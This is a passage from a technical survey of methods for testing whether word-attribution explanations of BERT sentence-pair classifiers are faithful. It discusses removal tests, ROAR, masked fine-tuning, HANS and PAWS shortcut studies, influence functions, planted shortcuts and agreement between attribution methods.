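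This result reflects a limit of the measures more than an error. If a model's output hardly depends on its input, removing any one word changes little. A comprehensiveness score near zero can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model used no particular word. Kamp and colleagues suggest using such scores to check the model rather than the explanation, since values near zero correctly showed that the model had found no accidental pattern in the data.

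### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

Fine-tuning on SNLI uses complete sentences, so it does little to determine what BERT should output for "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing a", or for a hypothesis with a mask token at the end. When the probability of contradiction falls from 0.95 to 0.55, part of the fall may come from lost evidence and part from the unusual input. Kamp and colleagues cite Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) for the general problem that evaluations become unreliable when the test inputs differ from the training data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the effect of such a removal reflects how the model extrapolates and not the word's actual role.

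Delaunay compared deleting words with replacing them with a placeholder. For random words, the fall was about 50% larger with the placeholder. The two treatments would give similar results if the fall measured only lost evidence, so this is some direct evidence that it also measures something else.

Comparing with a random ranking does not remove this problem, because deleting some words makes a sentence more unusual than deleting others. Deleting "boring" from "a boring class" leaves an ordinary phrase, while deleting "is" from "A man is playing a banjo" leaves a broken sentence. A method that ranked grammatical words first could therefore score better than a random ranking because it damages sentences more, even if the model had not relied on those words for the label.

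Models can also stay confident on unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues (2018) removed words step by step from inputs that included SNLI pairs. According to Atanasova and colleagues, such work found that models remained confident after losing most of their input, even when the remaining words looked like nonsense to people. For example, a model might still confidently predict contradiction when "playing" is the only word left in the hypothesis.

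This is a problem for sufficiency in particular. If a model makes confident predictions on nonsense, getting the same label from four words is weak evidence that it relied on them in the full pair. But some of these cases may still be faithful, because a model that labels a single hypothesis word a contradiction may use the same shortcut on complete pairs. The removal test cannot distinguish the two possibilities, since both produce the same output on the shortened pair.

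A partial check is to run the same test three ways, by deleting words, replacing them with mask tokens, and replacing them with sampled words. If a method beats the random ranking by a similar margin in all three, its lead is unlikely to come from the unusual inputs that one of them creates.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, makes the damaged inputs familiar by training a new model on them. DeYoung and colleagues describe AOPC as similar in concept, except that it reuses the existing model. Applied to SNLI, ROAR has four steps:

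1. Compute attributions for every pair in the training and test data.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-ranked words, for example 10%, from all pairs.
3. Train a new model on the damaged training data and measure its accuracy on the damaged test data.
4. Repeat with other shares, and compare the curve with one for random removal.

If the ranking found informative words, removing them should lower accuracy faster than removing random words. Unfamiliarity with incomplete sentences can no longer explain the drop, because the new model was trained on them.

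However, the test now concerns a different model. Suppose the original model ignored the premise and relied on "banjo", and the explanation correctly ranked "banjo" first. Once "banjo" is removed, the new model may learn to use other words that predict the label equally well. Accuracy then stays high, and the correct explanation appears to be wrong. Madsen and colleagues note that models with identical accuracy can work differently internally, so the new model may not work like the old one. ROAR measures whether the top words carry information about the label that the remaining words lack, which depends on the dataset as much as on the model.

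Recursive ROAR addresses this redundancy. It removes a small share of the words, trains a new model, computes new attributions for that model, and then removes the next share. If the second model has switched from "banjo" to another clue, the new attributions should rank that clue highly, and the next step removes it. If the method finds the important words each time, the redundant evidence will eventually run out and accuracy will fall. The test measures whether the method generally finds informative words across a sequence of models. It doesn't establish whether a particular heat map is true of the original model.

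The pattern of gaps can leak the label in both versions. If a method mostly selects words from the hypothesis for neutral pairs and from both sentences for contradiction pairs, the new model can learn the label from where the gaps are. Accuracy would then stay high even though the removed words were important. Deleting words outright hides the exact positions of the gaps, but the new model could still use the lengths of the two sentences.

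The amount of computation is another obstacle. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, so integrated gradients with 50 steps needs about 27.5 million forward passes and as many backward passes before the first retraining. With ten removal shares, recursive ROAR repeats this calculation ten times. Comparing several methods over several random seeds multiplies the computation further, and none of it produces a faithfulness score for an individual prediction.

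### Fine-tuning with masked words

Researchers can also make masked inputs familiar to the model by including them in fine-tuning from the start. The model receives some pairs with randomly chosen words masked, together with their original labels. Researchers can then run the ordinary removal tests on this same model without retraining it, which takes less computation. Madsen and colleagues credit earlier work from 2024, also by Madsen and others, with using this approach in fine-tuning. They extend it to pre-training in their own model, Steerling-8B, by masking each token with a probability that varies between 0 and 1.

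Masked training also gives the model's output on an incomplete pair a clear meaning. If the masked words are chosen at random, the output that minimises the training loss is the share of each label among all pairs with the same visible words. Suppose that, across all possible hidden words, 40% of pairs with the premise of the running example and a hypothesis "A man is playing a …" are contradictions. A well-trained model would give contradiction a probability of 0.40. If the full pair gets 0.95, the difference of 0.55 measures how much the word "banjo" adds to what the other words suggest.

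Masking a word may give a different result from deleting it. If a hypothesis mentions a bluegrass festival, the model can predict that the masked instrument is a banjo, so masking the word hardly changes the output. In the dispute that Sarpong and Commey describe, masking falls on the side that averages over values compatible with the rest of the input. A low score then means that the word was predictable, and the model may still have relied on it in the full pair.

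BERT's pre-training with the mask token helps here, but the extra step is still needed. A removal test can mask half of a pair or more, far more than pre-training did, and BERT was pre-trained to guess the masked words rather than to classify pairs.

The method has two other limits. First, training with masked words changes the model and may teach it to spread its reliance over several clues, so that losing one matters less. The results are then valid for the new classifier but cannot confirm an explanation of one already in use. Second, random masking covers only a small share of the possible sets of visible words. A sentence pair with 20 words in total has more than a million such sets, and those left after removing the most important words may be rare among the random ones. Even so, the method is the most direct answer to the objection for anyone who can still choose how to fine-tune the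 classifier, and the additional training is practical for a model of BERT's size.

### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues, whose gradient correction GIM came up earlier, also proposed a normalised AOPC to make scores comparable between models. Some models lose confidence after almost any removal, while others keep it until most of the words are gone. The same AOPC can therefore be excellent for one model and poor for another. The normalised version relates the score to the lowest and highest values that any order of the same words could achieve:

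normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Two hypothetical models can have the same AOPC of 0.33 but very different normalised scores. If the possible values range from 0.05 to 0.35 for the first model, its normalised score is (0.33 − 0.05)/(0.35 − 0.05) = 0.93. If they range from 0.20 to 0.70 for the second, its normalised score is (0.33 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20) = 0.26.

Ten words can be removed in 3,628,800 orders, but these orders pass through only 1,024 different sets of words, so 1,024 model calls are enough to find the exact limits. Twenty words have 1,048,576 sets, so an approximate search that follows only the most promising orders is more practical.

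Normalisation makes AOPC scores comparable across models, so it is most useful when comparing BERT with another classifier. It doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The removal order with the highest AOPC may be the one that breaks the sentences most effectively, and a method that removes words in a similar order would then get a high normalised score. Normalisation also doesn't change how methods rank for a single pair and model, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number.

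### A definition with two conditions

Madsen and colleagues (2026) combine the requirements of a removal test in a formal definition. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a given model, a given set of interventions and a given tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

1. Agreement: the attributions predict the effects of the interventions to within ξ.
2. Validity: the model's training covered the altered inputs, either by including them or by explicitly preparing the model for them.

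An intervention could mask a word or group of words. Let Δ be the observed change in the logit, and Δ̂ the change predicted from the attributions without rerunning the model. Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is the tolerance.

The invented model from earlier shows what the first condition requires. Its contradiction logit is 4 with both instruments, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 3, which correctly predicts the fall in the logit when either word is removed. For removing both, the scores add up to a predicted fall of 6, but the actual fall is 4. The Shapley values, 2 for each word, correctly predict the fall from removing both but underestimate the fall from removing either one by 1.

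No other pair of word scores can match the effects of all three removals either. Each score would have to be within ξ of 3, and their sum within ξ of 4, so ξ must be at least 2/3. Scoring each word 7/3 achieves this minimum. An explanation with 1 for each word and 2 for their interaction predicts all three effects exactly, because removing one word loses both that word's effect and the interaction, or 3 in total. The agreement condition therefore gives a reason, independent of what readers find convincing, to score pairs of words.

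The condition is informative only for interventions the method has not already used. Leave-one-out agrees perfectly with single-word removals because it computes its scores from those removals. A fair test would use other interventions, such as removing two or three words at once.

Ordinary removal tests on BERT fail the validity condition because standard fine-tuning includes no sentence pairs with missing words. Masked fine-tuning meets the condition only when the test masks words rather than deleting them. ROAR trains a new model on incomplete pairs, so it does not establish validity for the original model.

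The definition improves on a bare comprehensiveness score because it requires researchers to specify the interventions in advance, and its tolerance expresses the degree of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to measure. But it comes from a company team that designed its own model to meet such conditions, and it is not yet a common standard. Validity is also hard to verify, because a model may have seen a few pairs with most of the hypothesis masked and still handle them badly. Researchers should therefore check the model's accuracy on randomly masked pairs before trusting a removal test.

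### When a gap changes the correct label

Sentence pairs have a further problem that masked training only partly solves. Removing a word from one sentence changes its relation to the other, and often the correct label, whereas a film review usually keeps the same sentiment when a word is removed.

Suppose the premise and hypothesis are both "A man is playing a guitar". Deleting "guitar" from the premise changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, because the premise no longer supports the whole hypothesis. If the word is deleted from the hypothesis instead, the label remains entailment, because the shorter hypothesis still follows from the premise. The same asymmetry affects the other labels, except in sentences with words such as "not" or "only".

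| Original label | After deleting a key word from the premise | After deleting a key word from the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | often neutral | usually still entailment |
| Neutral | usually still neutral | can become entailment |
| Contradiction | often neutral | can become entailment |

In the running example, deleting "banjo" leaves the claim that a man is playing something, which follows from the premise. A model that then predicts entailment is right, but a test that measures F1 against the original labels, as Atanasova and colleagues' does, counts the prediction as an error. Comprehensiveness does not use the correct labels, but it will also tend to favour premise words in entailments, because removing them creates a mismatch.

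Masking a word is less misleading than deleting it in this respect. Deletion can leave an ordinary sentence with a different meaning, so that "A tall man is playing" becomes "A man is playing" with no sign that anything is missing. A mask token marks the missing word's position, and a model fine-tuned with masks can treat the label as uncertain.

In paraphrase identification, removing a word from only one sentence can create a mismatch that distorts AOPC. Suppose a model gives the questions "Is Rome safe at night?" and "How safe is Rome at night?" a 0.92 probability of being paraphrases. Removing "Rome" from only the first question lowers the probability to 0.40, and removing it from only the second lowers it to 0.45. Removing it from both restores the match, and the probability is 0.90.

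If an explanation correctly ranks the two occurrences of "Rome" first, the probability is 0.52 below its original value after the first removal and 0.02 below it after both, so the AOPC is 0.54/3 = 0.18. Another explanation might rank "Rome" and "night" first, both from the first question. If removing both lowers the probability to 0.25, its AOPC is (0.52 + 0.67)/3 = 0.40. An explanation that lists half of each match therefore scores higher than one that lists the whole match. The four-term formula avoids this problem and gives the two occurrences of "Rome" an interaction of 0.92 − 0.40 − 0.45 + 0.90 = 0.97.

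Sufficiency has the opposite bias. If the model receives only "Rome" and "Rome", the two texts are identical, and it will probably classify them as paraphrases. It might do the same for "at" and "at", so almost any matching words can look sufficient. Random words are a poor control because they rarely match. A better control would draw random pairs of matching words. Similarly, a control for comprehensiveness should remove the same number of words from each sentence as the explanation does.

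Replacing a word can avoid both the gap and the uncertain label. The earlier test, for example, changes "guitar" to "banjo" in the premise, which produces an ordinary SNLI-style pair whose correct label is entailment. Changing "banjo" to "guitar" in the hypothesis instead would not distinguish a model that compares the instruments from one that only looks for "banjo", because both models' predictions would change. Such edits test one suspected reason at a time and do not score a whole ranking, whereas planting a known shortcut in the training data makes it possible to check where a method ranks the responsible words.

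## Testing explanations where the right answer is known, and checking that they are stable

An explanation is easier to judge when we already know what the model relied on. Researchers have found that models trained on sentence pairs often use shortcuts, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment or paraphrase, or picking up clues to the label from the hypothesis alone. We can test an explanation by checking whether it reveals a shortcut the model is known to use.

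### Word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three versions of the overlap shortcut.

| Shortcut | Assumption | Pair that it wrongly labels entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | a premise entails any run of adjacent words in it | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
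| Constituent | a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

MNLI does little to discourage these assumptions. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify these pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation.

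McCoy and colleagues used templates to build HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set of 30,000 pairs. The shortcuts give the right label for half the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, reached 84% accuracy on the MNLI test set. Its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would give 50%, was as follows.

| Correct label | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
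|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Not entailment | 16% | 4% | 16% |

When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT was never right. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, but did about equally well on both labels, so their mistakes don't seem to come from an overlap shortcut.

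Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to about 100% in all six groups, but this doesn't show that BERT had learned to analyse sentences correctly. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out passive premises that entail the hypothesis but kept those that don't. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, although it had got them all right before the extra training, probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

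Paraphrase models have the same weakness. PAWS includes question pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Zhang and colleagues found that BERT fine-tuned on QQP was 90.5% accurate on QQP but only 33.5% on the PAWS questions. About 31% of these questions are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a model that labels every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised accuracy on the PAWS questions to 85.0% and left accuracy on QQP unchanged.

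These results are useful for testing explanations, but overlap is hard to recognise in a heat map. In the pair about the doctor and the actor, a model that relied on overlap would use "doctor", "paid" and "actor" in both sentences. A model that handled the passive correctly would use those words too, but it would also need "was" and "by", so high scores for "was" and "by" would count against the overlap explanation. A table of word-pair scores might link each word to its copy for both models, and it has no entry for word order. Swapping "doctor" and "actor" in the hypothesis is a more direct test, because a model that ignores word order would give both versions the same label.

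### Blank the premise first

The second kind of shortcut is easier to detect. McCoy and colleagues cite two studies from 2018 in which models given only the hypothesis did far better than chance on NLI datasets. The word "not", for example, often appears in contradictory hypotheses.

The first check on any cross-sentence explanation should be to run the model again with the premise's words replaced by mask tokens and the hypothesis and special tokens left in place. If the label and its probability hardly change, the prediction did not need the premise, or therefore any relation between the two sentences. An explanation that links "guitar" to "banjo" would then describe a relation the prediction did not need. For paraphrase models, the same check can be run by masking each question in turn.

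Some predictions will stay the same under this check by accident. A model might answer "neutral" whenever the premise is blank, regardless of the hypothesis. On a balanced dataset, about a third of its labels would then stay the same. Running the model with both sentences blank reveals such a default. An unchanged label is only informative if it differs from the default or if the hypothesis makes it clearly more probable than it is when both sentences are blank.

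A blank premise is also an unfamiliar input unless fine-tuning included masked words. One can repeat the check with a premise from another pair, which is at least an ordinary sentence. This works well for entailments, because an unrelated premise should not entail the hypothesis, but less well for contradictions in SNLI. Both sentences in an SNLI pair are supposed to describe the same scene, so a hypothesis about a banjo player often still contradicts a random premise.

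Even a clear result is not conclusive, whichever way it comes out. If the prediction stays the same, the model may still have used the premise. It could both compare the instruments and react to the word "banjo", and either could be enough for it to predict a contradiction. Changing "guitar" to "banjo" in the premise would help test this, because a model that compares the instruments should become less confident of a contradiction.

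If blanking the premise changes the prediction, the premise mattered, but the model may not have compared the sentences properly. A model that relies on word overlap would also pass this check, because blanking the premise removes all the shared words. The check therefore detects only shortcuts that use the hypothesis alone. It takes one extra forward pass per pair, so running it on a whole test set is practical.

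### Tracing NLI predictions to training examples

HANS shows how a model behaves on average, not whether it used overlap for one particular pair. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tried to answer that question by tracing predictions to training examples. (This is not the group that developed Contrast-CAT.)

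An influence function estimates how the model's confidence in a prediction would change if a training example were missing. For training example *i*, the score is

influence(*i*) = ∇*L*(test) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*i*)

∇*L*(*i*) is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the model's parameters. ∇*L*(test) is the same gradient for the test input, using the model's predicted label. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the training example's gradient into an estimated change in the trained parameters. Training examples with positive scores support the prediction, and those with negative scores oppose it.

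The theory guarantees accurate scores only for strictly convex models, which BERT is not, so Han and colleagues tested the approximation. They trained BERT-base on 10,000 film review sentences from SST-2 and, separately, on 10,000 MNLI pairs labelled entailment or non-entailment, keeping the lower eight layers fixed to save computation. They then removed the 10% of training examples with the highest influence on a test input, retrained the model, and measured its confidence again. Confidence fell by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for NLI. Removing random examples changed it by −1.7% for sentiment and +0.1% for NLI. The scores are therefore informative about groups of examples, but this test is weaker evidence for the rank of any single example.

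Han and colleagues then compared influence scores with gradient times input. They used 50 sentences from SST-2 and 30 pairs from HANS, one from each subcategory. In one test, they deleted a word from the input and checked how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed the same.

| Deleted word | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
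| Most negative score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Deleting the most positive word was expected to change the list most, because it should weaken the prediction. It did for sentiment but not for NLI. In another test, training examples that contained the most positive word tended to have high influence for sentiment, while NLI showed the opposite pattern.

They concluded that the two kinds of explanation agree on sentiment but not on NLI. They also argued that word highlights "will necessarily fail" to explain NLI predictions, because highlights score tokens one at a time, while an NLI label depends on interactions between several words or spans.

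#### Overlap in the influential examples

Influence scores showed that, for HANS pairs, the training examples with the strongest positive or negative influence tended to have many words in common between premise and hypothesis. Single-word scores can't express this pattern. Han and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the relationship between influence and word overlap. A large positive coefficient means that overlap is concentrated at both ends of the influence ranking.

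The average coefficient for overlap, in thousandths, was 3.28 for HANS pairs that the model labelled entailment and 3.30 for the others, so the model seems to have responded to overlap even when it did not predict entailment. For 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, the average was only 0.65. Adding "not" to the hypotheses of entailed HANS pairs lowered the coefficient for overlap from 3.05 to 0.53 and raised the coefficient for negation from −1.13 to 0.27.

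This pattern suggests but does not prove that the model used overlap. Han and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient condition. A researcher also has to suspect overlap and measure it, because the method only produces a list of training pairs. Computing the list for one test input took about ten minutes with 10,000 training examples.

#### Must word highlights fail on NLI?

The general argument is right about relations, because no set of fixed word scores can reproduce a label that depends on whether two words match, as the example with two instruments showed. However, an NLI model doesn't always use such a relation. If it labels a pair a contradiction because the hypothesis contains "not", a heat map that marks only "not" is a good explanation. Whether word highlights fail therefore depends on whether the individual prediction relies on a relation, not on which dataset the pair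 comes from.

The experiment supports the argument less strongly than it seems to. In NLI, deleting either the most positive or the most negative word changed the list of influential examples much more than deleting a median word. The size of the scores therefore agreed with the influence functions, although the sign did not. The comparison also included only one word-scoring method, gradient times input. That method should be tested on cases where the important word is known before the disagreement is blamed on word highlights in general.

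### Planting a shortcut in the training data

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial words to real data so that the right explanation would be known.

1. Choose a shortcut, for example that one new token always means label 0 and another always means label 1.
2. Copy some training examples, insert the tokens at random places, and set the labels according to the shortcut. The copies make the training set 20% larger.
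3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be almost 100% accurate and the second should be at chance.
5. Compute attributions for the first model and check whether the inserted tokens come first.

The fourth step is essential because missing a shortcut counts against a method only if the model learned that shortcut. The BERT models were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while the models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

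Bastings and colleagues tested three kinds of shortcut. In the first, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The data were single texts: film review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

The table gives the precision for BERT, meaning the share of the top one or two places that the inserted tokens filled. The ranges cover the three datasets.

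| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask reference | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The length of the gradient vector, one of the simplest scores available, did best. LIME found single tokens almost every time but did worse when two tokens mattered together, so a test with only one-word shortcuts would have overstated how useful it is for sentence pairs. The ranking of methods didn't carry over to an LSTM, where gradient times input found the single token every time and gradient length often missed one token when two mattered together. All the figures come from a single training run per setting.

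Layer normalisation probably explains why the mean of the gradient did so badly. It subtracts the average of a vector's 768 numbers, so adding the same constant *c* to all of them changes nothing:

*f*(*x* + *c*) = *f*(*x*) for every *c*, and therefore Σⱼ ∂*f* / ∂*x*ⱼ = 0

The gradient taken before BERT's first normalisation has a mean of zero for every token, so ranking tokens by that mean reflects only rounding errors. These errors are probably largest where the gradient is largest, but their sign is arbitrary, so the important token would rank first in some texts and near the bottom in others. The results for the Wikipedia comments fit this account. The single shortcut token came first in 41% of the texts, but its average rank was 48.

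As described earlier, normalisation can cancel the scores from gradient times input. Integrated gradients with a zero vector as the reference input had exactly the same precision as gradient times input on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made no difference.

These results weaken the experimental case against word highlights. Han and colleagues used signed gradient times input on BERT, and in the planted tests this method often missed even a single decisive token. Their results on NLI may partly reflect the method's unreliable signs. The task could also have contributed, since the same method agreed with the influence functions on sentiment. Repeating the comparison with gradient length would help separate the two explanations.

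#### Planting a relation between two sentences

Bastings and colleagues' procedure could be adapted to sentence pairs, which they did not test. A researcher could insert a new token, either A or B, into each sentence, then label the pair "paraphrase" if the tokens match and "not a paraphrase" if they differ. All four combinations should be equally common, so that neither token predicts the label by itself.

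The blank-premise check then becomes part of the verification. The model should be right almost every time on complete pairs, and its accuracy should fall to 50% when either sentence is blank. A faithful word ranking would rank the two tokens highest, and a faithful pair score would show a large interaction between them. Inserting a single token into some ordinary pairs without changing their labels would keep the model from using the tokens as signs of an artificial example. Bastings and colleagues took the same precaution with their two-token shortcuts.

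This test would be a joint-encoder counterpart to the noun-matching test that Vasileiou and Eberle ran on Siamese encoders. Its main weakness would be that a planted signal is far stronger and cleaner than most natural ones. A method could therefore pass and still miss the conflict between "guitar" and "banjo", though one that failed would be a poor choice for finding relations.

### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

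Kamp and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, using datasets with no signal. They used the randomly labelled punctuation marks described earlier and two similar datasets, one of random mixtures of full stops and commas and one of mixtures of "table", "the" and full stops. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each dataset, with ten random seeds.

They then recorded the top-ranked token for each of 1,000 test sequences. If a method had no positional bias, that token would fall in each of the 20 positions about equally often. The table shows how far BERT's results were from that even distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

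| Method | "table", "the", full stop | Full stop, comma | Different punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Averaged gradients along a path | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| The same, times input | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SHAP (partition version) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

None of the methods was neutral, and the plain gradient had the strongest preference for certain positions on all three datasets. A statistical test ruled out random noise as the source of these patterns. The methods also favoured certain tokens. Averaged over the six methods, the distance for tokens ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 for BERT and from 0.06 to 0.29 for ModernBERT. ModernBERT had more token bias than BERT, but it had less position bias on two of the datasets and the same amount on the third.

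The experiment proves that a pattern in the top-ranked words can arise without any signal in the data. These preferences do not prove that the scores are false, because a model that has learned nothing useful still produces an output, and that output may really be more sensitive to the first token than to the tenth. Kamp and colleagues reply that all the methods would then show the same preference. But a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, while LIME measures the effect of removing words, so faithful scores could differ.

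The plain gradient did worst here, although gradient length did best at finding planted shortcuts. These results are compatible because a strong signal can outweigh a bias toward certain positions. The bias matters more when the signal is weak or spread over many words, as it may often be in ordinary sentence pairs.

A second experiment used real language. Each input had three sentences, all or none of which described a cause and its effect, and the models classified them almost perfectly. Kamp and colleagues included all six orders of each set of sentences, so with an unbiased method the top word should have come from the first, second and third sentences equally often. In BERT, it came from the last sentence slightly too often, especially when no causal relation was present.

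Both experiments treated the input as a single text. In NLI, the hypothesis comes last, so a similar preference would make a model seem to rely on the hypothesis more than it does. One can test for this by fine-tuning the same kind of model on NLI pairs with shuffled labels and counting how often the top word comes from each sentence. A simpler test for a paraphrase model is to swap the two questions. The correct label stays the same, so a large shift in attribution scores from one question to the other would suggest that position matters. The shift could come from the method or from the model, because BERT may treat the two orders differently.

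### When methods disagree

Most explanations can't be compared with a known right answer, so researchers often check whether several methods agree. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on DistilBERT, using 500 test examples per dataset and three training runs. The methods included DeepLIFT, which scores each input by how its activations differ from those on a reference input. They also included Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate Shapley values using integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

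Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of word pairs they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The table shows some of the average τ values and includes SST-2, a single-text task, for comparison.

| Methods compared | MNLI | SNLI | Quora | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
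| LIME, attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Methods agreed moderately well only when they shared most of their calculation. For an LSTM, agreement was clearly higher on single texts than on sentence pairs. For example, τ between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.50 on SST-2 and 0.65 on longer film reviews, but between 0.21 and 0.33 on the three pair datasets. DistilBERT showed no clear difference because agreement was low almost everywhere.

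Neely and colleagues argue that these low values do not show that the methods are wrong, because Kendall's τ covers the whole ranking, including words that hardly matter. In one film review sentence, the six heat maps looked similar, yet their average τ was 0.01. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single correct ranking exists, since if two words contradict each other, it is unclear which should rank higher.

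A simple calculation supports the first point. Suppose a sentence pair has 27 tokens, of which two matter and 25 don't. Two methods both rank the important tokens first, in the same order, but rank the others at random. Of the 351 possible token pairs, 51 include at least one important token, and the methods agree on all of these. On the other 300, agreements and disagreements cancel out on average. The expected τ is therefore 51/351, or about 0.15, even though the methods agree perfectly on the important tokens. LIME and integrated gradients have the same τ on SNLI, so we can't tell from τ alone whether they agreed on the top words. Comparing only the top few words would be more informative.

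Methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as with the differing definitions of interaction. The disagreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is stronger evidence of an error, because both are meant to approximate Shapley values. Their τ of 0.05 on Quora suggests that at least one of them approximates these values badly for DistilBERT, unless the two disagree mostly about unimportant words.

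Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. In the planted tests, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero reference had identical precision, and both often missed the shortcut. Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset. This is a reason to examine an outlier more closely, but not to trust a majority of methods that agree because they share the same calculation.

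Neely and colleagues recommend asking people whether the explanations match their intuition. This would measure plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness. When methods disagree, it is better to edit the words they disagree about. If one method marks "guitar" and another marks "man", changing each word in turn shows which change affects the prediction.

### When training runs disagree

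Fine-tuning BERT twice on the same data gives two different models, because the new classification layer starts from random values and the examples arrive in a different order. If explanations change from run to run, the cause may therefore be a real difference between the models or a fault in the attribution method.

The first step is to repeat the explanation on the same trained model. LIME and KernelSHAP use random sampling, which made their rankings unstable in Delaunay's tests, so any change between runs is estimation error. Gradient methods with a fixed reference input give the same result each time, apart from tiny numerical differences.

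Differences between trained models are harder to interpret. In the experiments with random labels, Kamp and colleagues found that the average distance between two runs' preferred positions was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. For preferred tokens, it was 0.19 and 0.23. On the causal sentences, where the models had learned the task, the distances were only 0.03 to 0.15, partly because the comparison used three sentence positions instead of 20 token positions. LIME was the most consistent method on the causal sentences, whereas Atanasova and colleagues found that its faithfulness scores on e-SNLI varied widely between runs. These findings don't directly conflict, because the two studies measured different things.

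Suppose an explanation marks "guitar" and "banjo" after one training run but only "banjo" after another. The method may be unstable, or the second model may have learned to ignore the premise. Repeating the earlier edit to the premise can help distinguish these cases. If only the first model switches to entailment, the explanations reflect a real difference between the models.

If both models react to the edits in the same way, a difference between their explanations is more suspicious, but it doesn't prove an error, because two models can give the same answers to a few edits and reach them differently. Stability across runs doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a method that always favours the last sentence would be very stable. Claims about what BERT learns from a dataset therefore need several training runs, while an explanation of one deployed classifier needs only that classifier.

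### When translations disagree

Translating a sentence pair changes the words but should preserve the reasons for its label. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) used this in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* to test explanations on NLI without removing any words. They relied on Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that have similar outputs.

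They fine-tuned the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R on English MNLI pairs, with three seeds each. They then computed attributions for English test pairs and for their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A separate program matched the words of each translation to the English words. When "8pm" corresponded to "20 Uhr" in German, for example, they added the scores of the two German words. They then calculated the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores.

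| Method | Vector length | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Layer activation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Saliency | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.23 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 0.15 | – |
| LIME | 0.04 | – |

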